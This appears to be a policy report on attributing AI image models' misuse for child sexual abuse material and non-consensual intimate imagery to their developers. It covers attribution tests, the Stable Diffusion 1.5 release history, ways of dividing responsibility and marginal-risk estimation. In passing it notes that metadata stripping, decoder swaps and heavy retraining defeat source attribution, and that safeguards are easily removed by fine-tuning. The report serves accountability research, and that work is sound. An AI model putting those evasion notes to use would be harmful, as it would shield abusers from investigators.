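A dataset maker gathers pictures from the web, a developer trains a base model on them, and modifiers turn the base model into derivatives. Distribution platforms host both. Some people download a derivative and run it themselves, while others use an app or website whose operator runs it for them. Kamachee and colleagues point out that part of the chain is a loop, because modifiers upload their derivatives and other people modify those.

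| Party | What it could do | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset maker | Remove known abuse images and label explicit ones | Abilities that the model learns by combining harmless pictures |
| Base-model developer | Filter the data, make the model resist tampering, or keep the weights private | Retraining by determined users, once the weights are public |
| Modifier | Refrain from making derivatives meant for abuse | Similar derivatives by other people |
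| Distribution platform | Refuse or remove abusive derivatives | Copies on other sites |
| App operator | Block requests, check the output and report offenders | Misuse on home computers |

The user could have prevented the abuse by not committing it, but a rating of developers has no grade for users.

Platforms can do more by refusing a derivative than by deleting it later. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied an anonymous forum where people request and share sexual images of real people. Its members had posted links to 1,451 derivatives that their makers described as explicit. Nearly all were on a single archive site, and 63 percent of the archived ones had disappeared at least once from the platform that first hosted them. Bans also move models to other platforms. After Civitai prohibited models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them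 to Hugging Face, according to reporting cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026).

Companies with no connection to a model can sometimes prevent more misuse than its developer can. Ding and colleagues map 11 kinds of technology that help people make, spread or profit from sexual deepfakes, including search engines, app stores and payment processors. They cite an audit of 85 "nudifier" websites, which produce fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. A deepfake site with more than 650,000 users closed in May 2025 after one unnamed service provider cut it off. The developers of the models behind those sites had no comparable way to shut them down.

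### Court cases and offenders' own words

A court finding that names the model would be the best evidence, because both sides can challenge the evidence and experts can examine the defendant's computer, but such findings are rare. In its prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, the Justice Department alleges that he used Stable Diffusion to make realistic sexual images of children. According to the government, Meta reported messages from an account whose user told a minor that he had made such images with the model, and the police later linked the account to Anderegg. The government also alleges that he installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop and added components that extended what it could depict.

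No court has yet found these allegations to be true. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, because Supreme Court precedent protects having obscene material at home when it depicts no actual child. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor still stand. Judge Lee explains in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) that the court took the allegations as true only for the appeal. The court's account of the facts also doesn't give the model's version number, so even a conviction might not show whether Runway or Stability AI released the model.

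Prosecutors generally have little reason to establish more than that, because the offence is making or sharing the image, and a jury can convict without knowing which model produced it. The Justice Department (2026) announced in June that a jury in Springfield had convicted a man of using AI to produce obscene images. It described the tool as "an AI image generation website", so a rater can't assign the case to any developer.

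The IWF reports that an image file's metadata (hidden text saved with the picture) can list the model, software and add-on files used to make the image. Anyone can remove the metadata, however, and careful offenders presumably do so more often, so a rater who relied on it would mostly count images made by careless offenders.

The tags on distribution platforms are a fairly reliable guide to which base model a derivative came from, because an uploader who wants people to use an add-on file has to say which model it works with. But a tag doesn't show that anyone used the file to make an abusive image.

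Offenders' statements are more direct evidence of misuse. Offenders have little reason to lie to each other about which model works, though some will be boasting or repeating what they have heard. The IWF's analysts have seen offenders warn each other away from cloud services, where the operator might identify them, and some forums ban users who try to make CSAM with those services. The IWF concludes that open-source systems remain offenders' "tool of choice". This is useful evidence about open models as a group, but it doesn't help a rater choose between two open-weight developers.

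### Names that the hotline withholds

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), a blog post from March, quotes an offender who was surprised at how uncensored a certain model was, but replaces the model's name with "[Redacted model name]". The charity's full report from the same month also removes the name of a tool from a complaint by a member of the public.

Neither publication explains why the model's name is redacted in the quotation, but the likely reason is that printing it would amount to a recommendation. Cui and colleagues similarly say they withhold the archive site's name to avoid directing attention to it. The IWF's other choices fit this explanation. It names xAI's Grok Imagine in a passage about offenders advising each other against using it, and Stable Diffusion as a well-known example of an image generator.

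The IWF's members include AI developers, so a reader could suspect that it left the model's developer unnamed to protect a member. Nothing in the March material supports this, and a charity trying to protect its members would be unlikely to have named xAI or Stability AI. But a reader can't rule it out without knowing whose model it was.

If the IWF redacts a model's name when offenders praise it, the published record will tend to omit the models that offenders like best, and a rater who counted only named models would rate their developers too highly. The IWF could avoid this bias without advertising the models by giving the names to a rater in confidence, or by publishing yearly totals for each developer after a delay. A total would be much less useful to an offender than a comment saying that a model has no restrictions.

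### Testing where an image came from

Investigators who have only the pictures can look for traces of the generator in them. These tests work very well when the source must be one of a few generators that the test has already seen. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) reports nearly 100 percent accuracy in that situation on all but one split of its data, and about 90 percent on that one. Accuracy is lower in harder set-ups. In *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026), a system with ten reference examples to compare against ranked the right generator first 62.3 percent of the time, which was still about twice as often as the best of three rivals.

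Both figures come from benchmark pictures, and a picture's subject affects the result. *ImageAttributionBench* (2026) links accuracy to similarity of content and calls for methods that work across different subjects. This seriously limits a rater, because very few organisations may lawfully hold the abusive images needed to check whether a test works on them.

For open-weight models, the test also has to recognise a base model after other people have altered it. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, designed a test for this. They pass several images from one source through an existing detector, which turns each image into a list of numbers, and keep the combinations of numbers that best separate known generators. Then they average over the images, so that differences in subject largely cancel out and the generator's own traces remain. If $f(S)$ is the average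 for a set of images $S$, and $c_g$ is the stored average for a known generator $g$, the test picks the generator with the smallest squared distance:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \lVert f(S) - c_g \rVert^2$$

The method classifies a set of images as coming from an unknown generator if the set lies too far from every known one. With eight images per set, it was fairly good at detecting unknown generators: given one set from an unknown generator and one from a known generator, it would rate the first as less familiar about 89 percent of the time. How well it traced derivative models to their base model depended almost entirely on how much someone had changed them.

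| Source of the images | Sets traced to the right base model |
|---|---|
| Lightly altered derivatives and merged models | 551 of 576 |
| Derivatives with heavy training in a new style | 1 of 360 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a different decoder | 0 of 24 |

The decoder turns the model's internal numbers into a visible picture. Changing it made version 1.5 look like version 2.1 in all 24 sets.

Confusing these two versions would seriously distort a rating, because Runway released 1.5 and Stability AI released 2.1 after filtering its training data. Suppose police seize 100 sets of images, all from derivatives of 1.5, half of them lightly altered and half heavily. At the rates in the table, the test would trace about 48 sets to 1.5 and miss nearly all of the heavily altered ones. If it assigned those to 2.1, as it did after the change of decoder, Stability AI would get roughly half of the blame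 for a model trained without that filter.

The method also needs several images from the same model, but one person may post pictures from three models on a forum. Chen and colleagues' list of difficult alterations is also incomplete. *CSF* (2026), which tests for a model's family rather than its exact version, lists six kinds of change that can make the traces harder to detect, including merging several derivatives and compressing a model so that it runs in fewer steps.

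Blaming a modifier requires an even finer test, which can tell apart derivatives of the same base model. For this purpose, Dayal, Garg and Sen (2026), in *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion*, built a collection of 140,000 images from Stable Diffusion XL and nine of its derivatives, two of which produce pictures that people can hardly tell apart. They argue that existing methods are poorly suited to the task because they tend to learn style. A test trained only on a derivative's anime images may learn to recognise anime rather than the model, and will then fail on a photographic image from the same model.

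Investigators can trace a derivative much more easily if they have the model itself, for example on a seized hard disk, than if they have only pictures it generated, however many. They can then compare its weights directly with those of possible parents. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 method that reconstructed a family tree of Stable Diffusion models this way, including both parents of a merged model.

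### A test on real abuse

Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual images and videos from the forum over 41 days and ran a commercial detector that ranks the likely source models. The detector attributed 42.4 percent of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3 percent to Flux, and 66.5 percent of the videos to Alibaba's Wan.

These figures are among the most direct available on which models people use for abuse. Each image was attributed to the model the detector ranked first, even when the detector's confidence was low. Chen and colleagues' results give reason for caution about heavily altered derivatives, though they tested a different method. Cui and colleagues see support for the figures in the add-on files and other derivatives that forum members shared, because Stable Diffusion XL and Flux were the most common base models there too. The two models rank in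 the same order in both sets, but Flux accounted for 29.5 percent of the shared derivatives and about half that share of the images. People may download Flux derivatives but use them less, or the detector may miss some of the images made with them.

The figure for Wan has more support, because Kamachee and colleagues found that Wan accounted for 94 percent of the explicit videos they counted on Civitai. On explicit Reddit forums, however, Wan had 40 percent of the search hits, second to Stable Video Diffusion with 46 percent. Searching for names and examining pixels can both produce errors, but usually different ones. A rater could reasonably say that Wan is probably the leading source of the forum's videos but be unsure whether it produced any particular one.

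### Apps that don't name their model

Operators of nudifier websites and apps disclose that they use AI but not which model, according to Ding and colleagues. They knew of no study that traces these services to the models behind them. Researchers who examined 20 such websites in 2024 had to rely on the features that the sites advertised. An operator may be running a derivative of an open model or paying for access to a closed one, so a rater can't assume that an open-weight model was involved.

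Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation that found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Together, the apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times. Some of those downloads were of general-purpose apps or by people who never undressed anyone, but even a small fraction of the total would exceed everything in the hotlines' records.

The pictures that these apps produce are also the hardest to trace. An undressing tool changes only the clothed part of a photograph, so most of the image still comes from a camera. Cui and colleagues found 2,363 such images, about 15 percent of all the abusive images they identified, and left them out of their source analysis because detectors often misclassify them as real photographs.

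*Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes testing the service instead of the pictures found online, to determine whether the model behind a website is a known base model, a lightly adapted version of one or something unrelated. The method relies on measurable differences in how models remove noise from the same picture. Someone would still need to try it on nudifiers, with photographs of consenting adults. A court could identify the model more easily by ordering the operator to disclose it, and lawsuits against several operators are already under way.

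### Who made Stable Diffusion 1.5

Even when investigators are certain that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced an image, it is hard to trace the misuse to a single developer. Researchers at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, including Robin Rombach, developed the underlying method with Patrick Esser of Runway, a company that makes AI video tools, and published it in December 2021. Stability AI then donated the computing time to train a larger version. The training data came from LAION, a German nonprofit whose LAION-5B dataset contains captions and links for more than five billion web images, but not the images themselves.

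Stability AI and its partners released the first public version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Runway trained an earlier version further on LAION's data to make version 1.5, which it posted on Hugging Face in October. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that Esser and Rombach had developed the model, and thanked Stability AI for the computing time. Stability AI soon withdrew the request. Around the same time, one of its executives said the company had been holding back new versions while it worked to prevent illegal and harmful uses. This suggests that at least one party had foreseen the misuse before 1.5 came out.

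In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the LAION-5B dataset contained links to CSAM. Child-protection organisations confirmed that about 1,000 of the linked images were CSAM. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) concludes from Thiel's work that early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on at least some illegal material. Stability AI responded that it had not released Stable Diffusion 1.5 and that it filtered the data for its own models. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. That month, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face without a public explanation, but other people already had copies and re-uploaded it.

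The confirmed abuse images made up roughly one five-millionth of the collection. Using them wronged the children in them, regardless of its effect on the model. But removing them would probably not have stopped the model from producing CSAM, because a model can combine lawful pornography with ordinary pictures of children. The much larger quantity of explicit material in the data probably mattered more. The model's trainers could have filtered it out, as Stability AI did for version 2.0 a month after Runway's release.

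Stability AI's position is accurate for 1.5 but less convincing as a defence for the whole 1.x generation, since the company paid for the training and helped release the earlier versions. The counts of explicit 1.x derivatives earlier in this report don't separate 1.5 from its predecessors, so a rater can't use them to determine Runway's share.

### Three rules for assigning responsibility

Suppose investigators trace 100 cases to version 1.5 and find that ten involved the model as released, while the other 90 involved derivatives that someone had trained further. (The numbers are invented.)

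A rater could assign all 100 cases to the base developer. This rule is simple, and it gives developers the strongest reason to take care before release. But the rater has to decide who the developer is. All 100 cases go to Runway if it is whoever published the weights, mostly to a few researchers if it is whoever designed the model, and all to Stability AI if it is whoever paid for the training. Choosing the publisher would also create a loophole, because a large company could pay for a model and let a small partner post it. The rule also treats a derivative that took months of work the same as one that took 15 minutes.

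Dividing the cases by contribution seems fairer. A standard method is the Shapley value, which is calculated as if the parties joined one at a time. Each party's share is the fraction of possible orders in which its arrival makes the harm possible. There would have been no model without the academic researchers. If either Runway or Stability AI could have published it, the researchers' arrival makes the harm possible in four of the six orders and each company's in one, so the researchers get about 67 cases and the companies about 17 each.

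Stability AI also supplied the computing time, though. If that was indispensable, and Stability AI would have published the model even if Runway hadn't, then Runway's participation never makes a difference. The researchers and Stability AI get 50 cases each, and Runway, which posted the file, gets none. Assuming that the computing time was indispensable raises Stability AI's share from 17 cases to 50. Each share also shrinks when more parties are indispensable. If LAION and the modifier were too, the researchers and Stability AI would drop to 25 each without having behaved any better.

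A third option is to count only the misuse that the base model allowed without retraining, which attributes ten cases to the publisher. Cui and colleagues cite research showing that Stable Diffusion models produce sexual images from plain requests but are worse at depicting named people until someone trains them further. Under this rule, Runway would be responsible for generic explicit images and some of celebrities, but for few of the images of private people, which are among the most harmful.

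| Rule | Academic researchers | Runway | Stability AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the publisher | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| By contribution, ignoring computing time | 67 | 17 | 17 |
| By contribution, computing time essential | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Only without retraining, to the publisher | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Excluding misuse that follows retraining makes sense if retraining is difficult. A developer whose model needs months of expert work before it does anything harmful has arguably done its job. But the IWF says that training an add-on file can take as little as 15 minutes, and by October 2022 people were already sharing ways to personalise Stable Diffusion. A developer that knows this and releases the model anyway shouldn't get the same credit. The rule would be better if it excluded only misuse that required more than a stated amount of further training, which a laboratory can measure.

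American state laws assign responsibility in yet another way. Ding and colleagues contrast Tennessee's law, which depends on what a tool was designed for, with Arkansas's, which depends on what someone used it for. Tennessee's approach would apply to an add-on file made to undress people, but probably not to any party in the table.

All of these divisions assume that the responsibility has to add up to 100. It does in a lawsuit for damages, where the victim should be paid only once, but a rating doesn't award damages. A rater can estimate separately how many cases each party could have prevented with reasonable effort, and count the same case against several parties. If filtering explicit images would have prevented 40 of the 100 cases, then everyone who could have insisted on the filter, including Runway, the researchers and Stability AI, is responsible for all 40. None of them can reduce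 its own figure by pointing to the others. The estimate of 40 will be rough, but it is based on something that a developer can change next time.

### Grades of confidence

A rater should publish its confidence in which model was misused separately from its confidence in who is responsible for that model. Four grades would be enough for identifying the model.

| Grade | Evidence required | Example |
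|---|---|---|
| Established | A court finding on the model, or a published examination of the offender's files | None of the cases above |
| Probable | Two independent kinds of evidence that agree | Wan as the leading source of the forum's videos |
| Possible | One kind of evidence, or an untested allegation | Stable Diffusion, version unknown, in the Anderegg case |
| Unknown | No evidence, or a name that the source withholds | The IWF's redacted model; most nudifier apps |

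Each grade should apply only to what the evidence identifies. An image test may justify "probable" for the Stable Diffusion family, "possible" for version 1.5 and "unknown" for the derivative. A rater need only record whether the parties accept, share or dispute responsibility and, if they dispute it, include each party's position. Responsibility for Wan would be marked as undisputed, because Alibaba both trained and released it, and responsibility for Stable Diffusion 1.5 as disputed.

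The grades also determine what a rater can count. If a developer has 20 established or probable cases and 80 possible ones, and another 300 cases are unknown, the rater should report a range of 20 to 100 cases for that developer and list the 300 separately. The rater should not divide the unknown cases among developers in proportion to the known ones, because the unknown cases probably involve a different mix of models. App operators conceal which models they use, and hotlines withhold the names of models that offenders recommend.

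## Estimating how much misuse a release added

Marginal misuse is the misuse that would not have happened without a model's release. A rater can only estimate it, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had kept the weights private. A court could establish that a man made abusive images with a particular model and still not know whether the release made any difference. Without it, he might have used another model the same week, learned Photoshop or given up.

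### Why a count of traced cases can be too high or too low

A rater who counts every traced case will overstate a developer's effect if the same people would have done the same thing with another tool. Kapoor and colleagues note that people had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images, and that a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020, two years before Stable Diffusion was released.

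The count can also be too low. According to Kamachee and colleagues, people who misused Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities at first. Over the following months, volunteers built personalisation tools and simple interfaces around the model, which put private people at risk too. Tools like these can outlast the original model, and an image made with them may later be traced to a different developer.

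In a hypothetical example, investigators trace 1,000 cases of misuse to a model, but 900 of them would have happened without its release. Another 500 cases, all traced to rival models, depended on tools that volunteers first wrote for this one. The release therefore added 600 cases, the 100 remaining traced cases plus these 500, so the traced count is 400 too high. A rater who subtracted the 900 but left out the 500 would count only 100 added cases, which is 500 too low.

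OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, an image generator of roughly photographic quality, in April 2022, four months before Stable Diffusion. It kept the weights private, filtered both the training data and users' requests, and suspended suspicious accounts. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make nonconsensual intimate images (NCII) of particular people on a large scale, so the early misusers of Stable Diffusion probably couldn't have switched to it. But if another group would have published a similar open model six months later, Stable Diffusion's release added about six months of misuse, plus whatever people built in that time.

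### Six questions about marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues published a framework for such comparisons in February 2024, based on how computer-security specialists analyse threats. It has six parts, and an analyst applies it to one kind of misuse at a time. Kapoor and colleagues used it to assess seven earlier studies, including a December 2023 report on NCII by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks.

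| Part of the framework | What the analyst has to establish | Graphika's report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, and how | Clear |
| Existing risk | How much of this misuse happens without open models | Partial |
| Existing defences | What already limits it, such as laws and takedowns | Missing |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add to that | Partial |
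| Ease of defence | Whether society can adapt to the addition | Partial |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer | Missing |

Graphika had good evidence that synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery was a growing problem. It found 34 services offering such imagery, which together had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the report linked the growth to open models, but the report didn't compare open models with closed ones or with Photoshop. Without that comparison, the report alone can't show how much open models added to the problem, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that a gap like this doesn't make a study wrong.

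Of the seven studies, only the 2023 study of CSAM by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff covered all six parts. It found that less than 1 percent of the material on offenders' forums was photorealistic and computer-generated. Such a figure is valuable as a baseline for later counts.

In their own preliminary assessment, Kapoor and colleagues also found "considerable marginal risk" for non-consensual intimate imagery, because open models can be tailored to specific people, non-experts can use the tailored versions, and users can easily get around the safeguards. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but they were judging the models of early 2024, and a rater shouldn't rely on that judgement now.

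A more basic limitation for rating developers is that the framework treats open models as a group. Even if the group added a great deal of NCII, the fifth developer to release an image model may have added very little. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people will keep misusing models that are already public, whatever safeguards future models have. That is a reason to expect later releases to add less than the first. They also say that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover harms nobody has thought of.

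### How AI companies use marginal risk

Several companies have since adopted the idea and chosen their competitors as the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

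Meta set a stricter test for calling a model dangerous. A model reached the critical threshold only if a given catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Taken literally, this means neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, because either could be used to cause the catastrophe without the other.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also say that misuse will stay the same when a second company relaxes its safeguards only if the people who misuse models know about the first company's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both.

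For image models, the first condition probably holds among committed offenders, who discuss models on their forums, but many teenagers will know only the most popular app. Switching isn't always easy either, because an add-on file works only with the base model it was made for. Someone with a large collection of files for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a reason to keep using that model. The third condition looks weakest, since an image model and a video model can do more together than either can alone.

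### Comparing each release with the last

Critics most often object that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of some misuse a year, and each new model raises the number by 5 percent. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what was already possible, but after ten releases there are about 1,630 cases a year.

Each release can add only a little risk to the one before it while the total grows too high. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must set a tolerable level of risk before measuring increments. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the problem is worse for open weights, because a developer can't withdraw them if the total turns out to be too high. It describes comparing each open-weight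 release with the previous one as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

The choice of baseline can determine how much misuse a release appears to have added. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines, a world with only 2023-level technology and one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers often don't make clear which they mean. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that some developers use other baselines, such as human performance or the company's own previous model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining its risk tolerance because its framework allowed marginal comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.

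The objection is a good one against companies that treat a small increase as no increase, but it is weaker against a rater who records each increase. In the example above, the ten steps add up to about 630 cases, which would be missed only if someone rounded each step to zero. A rater could therefore publish two figures for every release, one compared with the models available the day before and one compared with a fixed date. For image models, July 2022 would be a sensible choice because it was the last month before Stable Diffusion was released.

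A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that further training can weaken a model's protections after release, and recommends explicit triggers for repeating the comparison. It also says that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

### When one developer holds back

Stable Diffusion 2.0 shows how users can cancel out a precaution by using a different model. Those who found it poor at explicit content could stay with version 1.5, which was still on their computers, or move to Stable Diffusion XL eight months later.

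By the earlier estimate, filtering left the 2.x models with about 270 fewer explicit derivatives than expected from their popularity. If the people who would have made 200 of those used 1.5 instead, the filter reduced the total by only 70. Nobody knows how many people switched, so any credit a rater gives Stability AI, from none to all 270, depends on an assumption about that number.

How much misuse a developer can prevent by holding back depends on how much better its model is than what people already have. Stable Diffusion 2.0 wasn't clearly better than 1.5 for most users, so filtering it withheld little. XL was a real improvement. If Stability AI had released a well-filtered XL, people who wanted explicit pictures would have had to settle for 1.5's quality unless someone made the effort to retrain XL.

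The same reasoning applies to video, where a model's market share shows that people prefer it but is little evidence of what they would do without it. Alibaba's Wan accounts for nearly all the explicit videos on Civitai, but HunyuanVideo was also available, and Kamachee and colleagues say that a substantial fraction of AI videos online come from image generators with extra software attached. They add that this method is generally slower and gives worse results, so without Wan some users would presumably have made fewer videos or none.

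### Whether one unsafe model makes restraint futile

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that there's no point in safeguarding a new model once a comparable unsafe one is public. Their main reply is that small obstacles still stop unskilled teenagers.

Kamachee and colleagues also reply that the first widely available models shape what users expect and what other developers build, so early carelessness spreads. They give the example of the LAION dataset, which developers kept using to train image models until its makers cleaned it. They add that if most models have safeguards, legislators can write laws against deliberately removing the safeguards.

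All three replies are plausible, but the one about early models is strongest for the first developer in a field and gets weaker for later ones, who are also the most likely to argue that the capability was already public. Only the reply about small obstacles has quantitative evidence behind it, which comes from research on pirated books, music and films.

### What the piracy studies measured

The rise of 11 to 14 percent in legal sales that Kamachee and colleagues cite appears to combine two accounts of one study of e-books. *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers 2016) compared books whose publishers began paying a company to get pirate copies taken down with unprotected books. E-book sales of the protected titles rose by more than 14 percent relative to the others. Most of the increase came from deterring casual infringers and little from deterring professional piracy,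 which supports the reply about unskilled teenagers.

Another experiment, *Using Search Results to Fight Piracy*, found that even people whose first search suggested they wanted a pirate copy were more likely to use a legal source when pirate links were harder to find. But in a year-long field experiment, reported in *Internet “piracy” and book sales*, Hardy, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz (2025) removed unauthorised copies of some books but not others. This substantially reduced the unauthorised supply, yet the effect on sales was small and, in the standard analysis, not significantly different from zero.

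Studies of whole websites bear more directly on what a single developer can achieve. A 2023 memo from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, summarises several of them:

| Action | Effect on legal use |
|---|---|
| British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay alone | No increase |
| British internet providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014 | Use of legal subscription services rose by 7 to 12 percent |
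| The American government shut down Megaupload, then the largest site of its type | Three film studios' digital revenues rose by 6.5 to 8.5 percent |

When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, people went to other pirate sites. This weakens the argument from piracy research for acting alone, because a developer that filters its model while others don't is in much the same position. Blocking many sites at once worked, as did shutting down Megaupload, even though the same films were available elsewhere. If the comparison with AI holds, one developer's restraint will matter when its model would have been dominant or when other developers hold back too.

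Findings about film piracy may not apply to the misuse of open-weight models. Someone who can't pirate a film can buy it, so researchers can measure the change in legal sales. Someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate has no lawful source for one. If the first tool they try fails, they can find another or stop, and researchers can't use sales data to tell how many do each.

A 14 percent rise in sales doesn't mean that piracy fell by 14 percent. If a book sells 1,000 legal copies and people download 10,000 pirate ones, 140 extra sales would require only 1.4 percent of the downloaders to buy it instead. Others may have given up without buying anything. The 14 percent figure therefore can't be applied to abusive images.

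One difference supports Kamachee and colleagues. Making a sexual image of a real person risks prosecution and disgrace, and few people face either for downloading a novel, so obstacles might discourage more casual abusers than casual pirates. This reasoning doesn't apply to offenders who trade material on dedicated forums, because they have already accepted those risks and they help each other.

Most of the piracy studies also concern search engines, internet providers and hosts, which don't make films. Their closest counterparts in AI are the platforms that distribute models, so the studies are better evidence of what Civitai can do than of what Stability AI can do.

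### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on Discord during that period to download the models, then posted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

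The copies on Hugging Face amount to about one in seven of the almost 35,000 such models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, nearly all on Civitai. The comparison is rough, because the two counts differ in date and definition and because other copies went to an archive site. Still, the copies are weaker evidence that restraint is futile than they first appear. A casual user who once searched a popular website now has to learn that the models have moved and where they went.

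Hugging Face's response weakened the ban. Its rules prohibit sexual content made without consent, yet according to Kamachee and colleagues some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. In July 2026 Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reported that the nonprofit AI Forensics had found the platform still hosting tools for sexual deepfakes. The problem also persisted on Civitai. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched both platforms for coded terms associated with abusive material and found over 29,000 models, particularly on Civitai, although such a term in a model's name doesn't prove what the model is for.

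To estimate how much abuse the ban prevented, a rater would need total downloads across all platforms before and after May 2025. Even those totals would not count people who kept using copies they already had. On the available evidence, the ban looks more like blocking The Pirate Bay than shutting down Megaupload, because one large site acted while another stayed open, and motivated users quickly moved elsewhere.

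### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The correction itself is simple once a rater has an estimate of the share of misuse that would have happened without the release:

$$\text{added misuse} = \text{misuse} \times (1 - \text{share that would have happened anyway})$$

A, B and C, the three invented developers from the discussion of detection rates, had 0.8, 2.0 and 0.5 cases of misuse per million uses. Suppose A and C released models much like those already available, so 90 percent of the misuse of their models would have happened anyway. Suppose B's model was the first to do something new, and only 30 percent of its misuse would have happened anyway.

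| Developer | Cases per million uses | Would have happened anyway | Added per million uses | Added cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 90% | 0.08 | 8 |
| B | 2.0 | 30% | 1.4 | 140 |
| C | 0.5 | 90% | 0.05 | 20 |

With the correction, B's rate goes from two and a half times A's to more than 17 times A's. C still has a lower rate than A but adds more cases, because people use C's model four times as often.

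B also ranks last at every detection rate for downloaded models from 0.02 to 0.2, a range that earlier left A's rank uncertain. Over that range, B now adds between 0.35 and 3.5 cases per million uses, while C adds at most 0.125 and A stays at 0.08. At the table's detection rate of 0.05, B would add as little misuse as A only if 96 percent of B's misuse would have happened anyway.

A and C are much harder to separate. When the share is close to 100 percent, a small error in it changes the answer a lot. Raising A's share from 90 to 95 percent halves its added misuse to 0.04, which puts A ahead of C. Raising B's from 30 to 35 percent only lowers its figure from 1.4 to 1.3. So a rater can use this method to pick out a release that changed what people could do, but not to rank the releases that didn't.

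One way to estimate the share of misuse that would have happened without a release is an uplift study, in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the new model. A laboratory could give untrained adults a lawful stand-in task, with half of them using the new model and half using the best older one. If 60 percent succeed with the new model and 54 percent with the old one, about 90 percent of the successes with the new model would have happened anyway. The study measures ability but not motivation. A person who would spend an afternoon on a paid experiment might not bother at home, in which case the true share is lower.

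A rater could also look for a jump in misuse just after a release. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, saw faster growth in derivative models made to depict real people after Flux came out, though some of that growth may have happened anyway. A rater could similarly check whether misuse falls after a developer withdraws a model, but this test is weak for open weights because so many copies survive.

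### Equivalent models released at the same time

Subtracting what would have happened anyway undercounts misuse when several developers release equivalent models together. Suppose X, Y and Z each publish one on the same day, and people use each model in 100 cases of abuse that were impossible before. If X had held back, the people who misused its model would have switched to Y or Z, so X can correctly say that its release added nothing. Y and Z can correctly say the same, even though the three releases together added 300 cases of abuse.

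*Marginal Risk is BS*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the concept of marginal risk partly for this reason. It gives the example of three AI developers that each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing some disaster. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 99.2 percent. With only two developers, the chance is still 96 percent, so each of the three can claim to add only about three percentage points.

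Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions hold all five operators liable, and Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could face similar claims when several models contribute to NCII of one person.

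A rater has at least three ways to divide the 300 cases:

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release (X was an hour earlier) | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Equal share | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Leave-one-out, if everyone would switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, if 90 percent would switch | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The first-release rule makes sense when one developer is years ahead, but it is absurd when releases are an hour apart. It rewards companies for waiting until someone else goes first, and it exaggerates X's effect on misuse. If the 300 cases are a year's total and Y would have released its model a week later, X's release added about six of them.

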